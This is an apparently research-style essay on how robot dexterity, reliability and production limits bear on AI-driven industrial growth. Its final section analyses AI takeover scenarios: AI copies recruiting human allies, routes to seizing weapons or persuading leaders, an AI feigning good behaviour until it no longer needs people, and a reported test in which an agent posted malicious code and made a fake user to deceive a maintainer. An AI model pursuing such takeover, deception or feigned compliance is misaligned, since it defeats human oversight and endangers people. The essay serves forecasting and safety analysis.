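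Now suppose that every machine in the economy has to wait for its robot. The model handles idle equipment by dividing capital by the share of time it is in use, so each unit of output needs 4.8 times as much of everything, including buildings and power lines. Equipment still ages while it waits. The posts imply average depreciation of about 8% a year, which gives a growth rate of roughly

0.21 × (1.26 + 0.08) − 0.08 = 0.20 per year,

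where 1.26 is Binder's rate for plants that run every hour of the week. The economy would double every 3.4 years. The same slow robots are therefore a nuisance if the machinery keeps running, and cut the growth rate by more than four-fifths if all of it stops.

Most factories would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much of a machine's time goes to handling. A lathe that cuts for ten minutes and takes a person one minute to load has an 11-minute cycle. A robot at 30% of human speed would take 3.3 minutes to load it, reducing output by 17%. Output at a hand-assembly bench would fall by 70%, but benches are cheap and the factory can add more. Slow handling reduces the output of expensive equipment less because that equipment mostly runs without the robot.

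Breakdowns are a bigger problem than slowness. If ten robots work in a line with no stock of parts between them, and each is available 70% of the time, all ten are available together only 3% of the time. With three spare robots for every station, ready to step in at once and failing independently, the line could run 92% of the time. That would quadruple spending on robots, which is still within the tenfold case. Low robot prices can therefore make up for unreliability, as long as the robots fail at different times and something can move them in and out.

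Slow robots would also lengthen construction, though this would slow growth less than idle factories would. Binder's model represents this delay as the average time materials sit in an unfinished building, about half the construction period. If the delay for equipment is short, raising this average from three months to two years, which corresponds to four-year projects, lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.4 years.

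The faster versions of the forecast depend more on robot dexterity. The third post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that redesigned production could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Part of the gain comes from using more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would replace a worker at about 8% of present wages. For example, something like a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could replace a modern one with five. Much of that gain would disappear if robots were slow, fragile or unable to do a steelworker's job, because it depends on using more manual labour per tonne of steel.

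### Starting from today's factories

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. The present US economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so the second post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the switch would take. It uses energy production as a measure of size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

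If robots could replace all workers tomorrow and consumption stayed at its present level, energy output would double in 4.3 years with plants running as they do now, or in 2.4 years with plants running round the clock. Free labour would shorten the 4.3 years only to 4.1. With construction delays and a realistic savings rate, the first doubling would take four to five years and the second, in a typical case, another 2.3 years.

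These results suggest that hours of operation matter much more than robot cost. The best early robots might therefore be those that can tend existing machines at night, even if they can do little else. Loading identical parts into a machine tool is also a job that a simple gripper does well.

The model's robot stock passes 20 million around the fourth year, a demanding target for makers of reducers, the precision gearboxes in robot joints. Epoch AI estimates that current reducer output would support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, with human engineers in charge, Epoch AI considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would probably require simple designs without highly dexterous hands, since such hands could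 triple the number of reducers in each robot.

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Benjamin Todd, 2025) gives a much larger estimate, based on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each. If half that mass could become 80 kg robots, the car industry could make about 840 million robots a year, some 1,700 times the limit from reducers. The supply of metal and floor space is therefore a poor predictor of the supply of precise moving parts. Todd also expects less demand for "janky" robots at first, though warehouses, for instance, don't need human dexterity.

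### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, has one of the fastest robot build-ups. Production reaches a million robots a month by mid-2028 in one of its two endings and by the end of 2028 in the other. The total includes vehicles and specialised factory equipment as well as humanoids. Companies convert car factories to make robots, and AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. A fully independent robot economy would double about once a year, or faster while it could still trade with the human economy.

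A million robots a month is 12 million a year, which is above Epoch AI's plausible range for humanoids and two years sooner. *AI 2027* reaches this rate by assuming that superintelligent designers and managers convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. In the ending where humans stay in control, new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement by May 2028. The scenario therefore assumes that AI solves the problem of robot hands within months. *AI 2027* acknowledges that robots still need real-world testing, but expects good simulations to reduce the amount needed.

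The one-year doubling time is based partly on a calculation by weight. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tonnes. But the factory doesn't make its own steel, and a tonne of car body is much easier to produce than a tonne of robot fingers. Binder's tables are better evidence for the one-year figure.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates for advanced AI, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" These changes shift the robot build-up earlier or later, but don't affect how fast robots multiply once it begins.

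The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more sceptical. In a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), he says humanoids are nowhere near good enough. Once a working prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. His example is Starship, whose simple delivery robots worked well six years before the debate and still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies.

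Lee forecasts that going from 100,000 robots to 100 million will take 10 to 20 years. That is about ten doublings, or one every year or two, which is close to the pace that Forethought and Binder expect. They disagree with Lee mainly about when the prototype will be good enough to copy. On that question, Lee's concern about an elbow motor that grinds down within a week seems well founded.

### The tasks left to people

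Binder argues that if robots took over most work but people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take roughly ten years from today if the first two took about 6.6 years in total and each later one took 18 months. Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

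The arithmetic is right but relies on some generous assumptions. "One task in twenty" has to mean 5% of working hours. Every freed worker has to be able and willing to do what is left. If only a third of them switch, the limit is much lower:

| Share of work left to people | Possible growth if everyone switches | If a third of freed workers switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 34-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 7.3-fold |
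| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3-fold |

AI direction would help people switch to these jobs, since they could follow instructions on a phone to replace a seal, but they would still have to get to the site. Lee points out that such jobs are scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces, and that somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck. If a worker has to wait all day for a ten-minute job, that job takes a full day of labor.

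The share of work left to people may also rise as the economy changes. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction's share of output is four times what it is now, and machinery's is 16 times. If robots are worst at wiring buildings and repairing machines, tasks that make up 5% of work now might make up 15% in that economy, and the limit would be about sevenfold.

Against this, Binder's 20-fold limit assumes that nothing can substitute for the missing work. Economists usually describe such substitution with a number σ, which is zero if a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions and rises as one input can more easily replace another. In the standard formula, if people do a share f of the work, all of them switch to it, and machines do everything else without limit, output can grow by a factor of

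f^(−1/(1 − σ)), for σ below 1.

With f = 5%, this gives Binder's 20 when σ = 0 and 400 when σ = 0.5. The second figure is higher because some substitution is possible, as when a builder with few electricians but unlimited robots uses more prefabricated wiring. As long as σ is below 1, however, the hardest tasks eventually impose a ceiling.

### Models in which physical work comes last

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this idea to physical labour. In its numerical example, an economy needs one cognitive and one physical task, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. Until then, the human labour needed for the physical task limits growth.

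The 80-year gap comes almost entirely from the assumption that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing as the cognitive one. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. The ten-million-fold difference also looks doubtful on present evidence, since Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding model, π0.7, has a main network of only 4 billion parameters. The forecasting model also leaves out motors, sensors and wear, so it can't be used to estimate how long those will take to improve.

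The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects more generally that forecasts of explosive growth are a trivial result of assuming that returns to capital don't diminish. In a simple growth model, where output is proportional to K^α and K is the stock of capital, this means setting α to 1 or more. Growth stays exponential if α is exactly 1, but slows towards ordinary rates if α is even slightly less.

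This objection is true in the very long run but matters less over a decade. If α is 0.95, a 20-fold increase in capital slows growth by only 14%, and a thousandfold increase slows it by 29%. α should also be near 1 if machines can do all the work, because a second factory with its own mine, power station and robots should make about as much as the first. The objection is much stronger if robots can't do all the work. If the tasks left to people lowered α to 0.7, the same 20-fold increase would slow growth by 59%. So the critics and Binder disagree more about whether any essential work will be left for people than about economics.

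Robot bodies may not be the tightest limit on growth. In the comments on the first post in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argues that factories for advanced chips, which are complex and take years to build, could limit growth first. Binder, who hasn't studied the question in detail, replies that chips are a small share of the capital required and that the economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip factories.

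### Delay, slowdown or ceiling

A shortage of parts delays growth. If dexterous hands triple the number of reducers per robot, reducer output must double 1.6 more times to supply the same number of robots. At one doubling a year, that takes 19 months. Waiting for a better finger actuator also delays growth.

The growth rate is lower for as long as robots remain expensive, slow and short-lived. High prices alone seem unlikely to push the doubling time much beyond two years, but it could exceed three years if most other machinery has to wait for robots. If robots' fingers wear out too quickly, people will still have to do the jobs that need fingers, and the limit becomes those remaining tasks rather than the cost of robots.

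Only those tasks could cap output, and only if engineers can't design them away and there are too few people to do them. Even then, output could probably reach several times its present level before hitting the cap. Repairing old equipment is the clearest candidate, but it matters less as the economy grows. After four doublings, equipment from before the expansion makes up at most a sixteenth of the total.

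## What the limits mean for AI takeover scenarios

In the growth forecasts, people can do the work that robots' hands aren't good enough for. People can also do this work in some scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control and people can no longer stop them. But if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to do it, including repairing power stations.

### What each scenario needs from robots

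*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), by Coefficient Giving co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes a takeover that starts without robots. Karnofsky assumes AI that can do whatever a person could do remotely, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money and recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for the AIs. The only physical requirement is that enough computers keep running in places where opponents can't switch them off. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can act on Earth only through the internet.

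Robots matter later, when the AIs build up enough military strength to defeat everyone else. But allies, or workers who don't know whom they are working for, could do much of that work, so weak robot hands would slow this scenario but not stop it.

Other scenarios assume that armed forces are already automated. In Ajeya Cotra's version, which Steckler (2026) quotes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, rogue agents take over an AI company when governments and militaries may fully depend on its systems. Many of the weapons would fly or drive and have no hands, so robot dexterity would matter mainly for loading, launching and repairing them.

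Steckler, a former company commander, says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of the company's helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, worth about $400 million, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Crews still launch large attack drones from catapults, and somebody has to switch on the small ones by hand. The US military also replaces old equipment slowly, and used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. This is good evidence about today's forces, but most of it concerns how military institutions work rather than what actuators can do.

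Steckler also argues that takeover is improbable because it would require many unlikely things to happen together. However, the article lists three routes: seizing existing weapons, building new ones, and persuading leaders to order their forces to stand down, which requires no robots. If each route takes four independent steps, and each step has an even chance of working, a given route succeeds about 6% of the time, but at least one of the three succeeds about 18% of the time. The steps probably aren't independent, since an AI that can manage one is more likely to manage the next.

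*AI 2027* assumes that the AI needs robots to kill almost everyone, but not to take control. In its "race" ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. By then the AI has won the trust of officials, but the robot build-up hasn't begun. In 2028 people build the factories under the AI's direction. The AI kills almost everyone only in mid-2030, and a short summary of the scenario gives the condition as "a sufficient number of robots".

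The physicist Shahin Kaveh argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that a superintelligence can't simply outplay physical bottlenecks as it would a chess opponent. That is a reasonable objection to extinction in 2030. But if the build-up took until 2045, the people in the scenario would still have lost control in 2027.

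Hands matter most for the robot workforce. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, that workforce would probably include humanoids, which would operate machinery designed for people, not serve as weapons.

### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for the point at which AI no longer needs people. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The population includes its physical equipment: the chips, the factories that make them, the power stations, the mines, and the robots that run and repair all of these. If AI could run a power station through robots but people still do the work, the AI isn't self-sufficient.

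A RAND Corporation report uses a similar condition. According to The Sociable, it lists four things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Forecasts of when AI will reach this milestone differ by decades. The table also includes AI researcher Ege Erdil's forecast from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), though it is for "full automation", a slightly different milestone.

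| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | robots can replace people entirely | by mid-2030 |
| Cotra | self-sufficient AI | possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| Timothy B. Lee | self-sufficient AI | under 10% by 2046, median about 2076 |

Lee also gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's dates assume that present actuators are good enough and just need to be made in larger numbers. In a later post, Cotra expects AI to be barely able to do AI research entirely on its own within a couple of years, and to do it better without people about three years after that. In this view, the resulting systems could quickly learn to operate robots, and running the whole chain of chips and power without people would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and "manufacturing enough actuators". Making more actuators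 would help much less if robot fingers still wear out within weeks.

Limited robot dexterity constrains self-sufficiency more than growth. In Binder's arithmetic, robots that do 95% of the work allow 20-fold growth, because people do the other 5%. An AI population with nobody to do that 5% would eventually break down, perhaps because no robot could replace a seal in a power station's cooling pump. It could shrink the problem by abandoning the parts of the economy that feed, clothe and house people, and by building power stations that robots can repair, but it would have to build them while it still had people to do repairs.

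Short-lived hands create another problem, because a self-sufficient robot workforce has to make its own replacement hands. Suppose a pair costs $6,000 and half of that pays for labour at $30 an hour, counting everyone from the miner to the assembler. The pair then takes 100 hours of human work, or 333 hours for robots working at 30% of human speed. If the hands last 500 hours, the robots spend two-thirds of their working time replacing them. If the hands last 10,000 hours, they spend 3%. Below 333 hours, the workforce can't maintain itself unless people make hands for it.

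Better robot hands wouldn't be enough on their own. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that automating those jobs is profitable, so companies will already have trained AI to do them, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

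Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanlike robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In that case, the limits of motors and fingers would have little bearing on when a takeover could happen. Lee expects such technology to take decades.

### Does needing people make AI safe?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. The electricity grid has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and their supply chain is among the most complicated in the world. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have reason to make sure first that it could run everything itself, which would take practice. Practice at manufacturing chips would be easier for people to notice than lies about the AI's goals.

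This is a strong argument against early extinction. Stocks of parts would keep an AI running for longer, but probably not long enough. If processors last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, 37% of them will still work after six years, and an AI could keep running on fewer. The grid would probably fail long before too few processors were left.

The point about detection is weaker. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as fast as they can to save time and money. An AI learning to run a chip factory would then look like an ordinary business project, and its owners would be paying for it.

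The argument also assumes that the AI plans sensibly for the long term. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI could also overestimate what its robots can do.

An AI that needs human workers could still rule them. Farmers and electricians don't run the country just because the government depends on them. Workers can use that dependence against a ruler only if they know what is happening, can act together and can afford to stop work. In *AI 2027*, people move to the new industrial zones for the high pay, and most have no reason to think anything is wrong. A strike at a power station would cut off homes and hospitals as well as data centres, although engineers could in principle disconnect only the data centres.

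A current AI model may try to trick a person who is in its way. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Managing millions of workers who don't know whom they serve would be far harder than trying to trick one person.

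Takeover scenarios depend heavily on how many people an AI needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people, around 1% of the world's workers, sustain today's AI systems. That is too many to coerce in secret, but an AI with enough money could pay them. It would also have a reason to keep alive the people who feed and treat those workers, but not necessarily everyone else. Cotra thinks a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough if the number fell to a few thousand. Lee doubts that it will fall that far while robots still need help at scattered sites.

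An AI's dependence on people may also hide the danger it poses. The AI in *AI 2027* could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. It behaves well for two more years while people build its robots, and most of them conclude that it is safe. So good behaviour from an AI that still needs people is poor evidence of how it will behave when it no longer needs them.

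### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published a week later, gives a takeover risk of about 10% for the next year and, if development doesn't slow, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

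Three years is very little time to build a robot workforce. Forethought expects that going from a perfect humanoid to millions of them would take years, and no company has a perfect humanoid. Epoch AI considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year achievable by the end of 2030. If output doubles every year to reach that rate, one to two million humanoids will exist at the end of 2029.

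At 30% of human speed and 70% uptime, a robot does about 35 hours of human work in a week, roughly one full-time job. One to two million robots could therefore replace about as many workers, at most about a tenth of the tens of millions in Cotra's guess. The same number of robots working nonstop at human speed could replace four to nine million workers, but only in jobs their hands could do. Factory arms and driverless vehicles would add to this, and better-designed factories would need fewer workers. Even so, self-sufficiency through robots by late 2029 looks very unlikely unless production grows as fast as it does in *AI 2027*.

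But Christiano's warning doesn't depend on AI being self-sufficient. In the lecture, takeover meant that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen taking on the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but deaths aren't part of the definition. The short timescale comes from software. Christiano's main short-term worry, in a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that AI increasingly automates its own development. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario that could follow, without mentioning a robot workforce: AI agents gain control of the company that made them, copy themselves outside it, take over infrastructure that runs on the internet, and then overthrow the government.

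The shortage of robots is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could do without people by 2029, but not to dismiss Christiano's warning. Steckler's objection that control of computer networks would not give an AI control of armies is more relevant to that warning, and it depends little on how good robot hands are.

Limits on actuators and dexterity would affect how long an AI in control still needed people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027. If he is right and full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median, a superintelligence would depend on human workers for about 13 years. The two forecasters disagree about much else, so this is only an illustration. The gap could be much shorter on Cotra's dates. Cotra wants someone to work out how many people AI now depends on and track the number each year. Counting humanoids wouldn't be a good substitute,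 because specialised machines could replace many of those people first.
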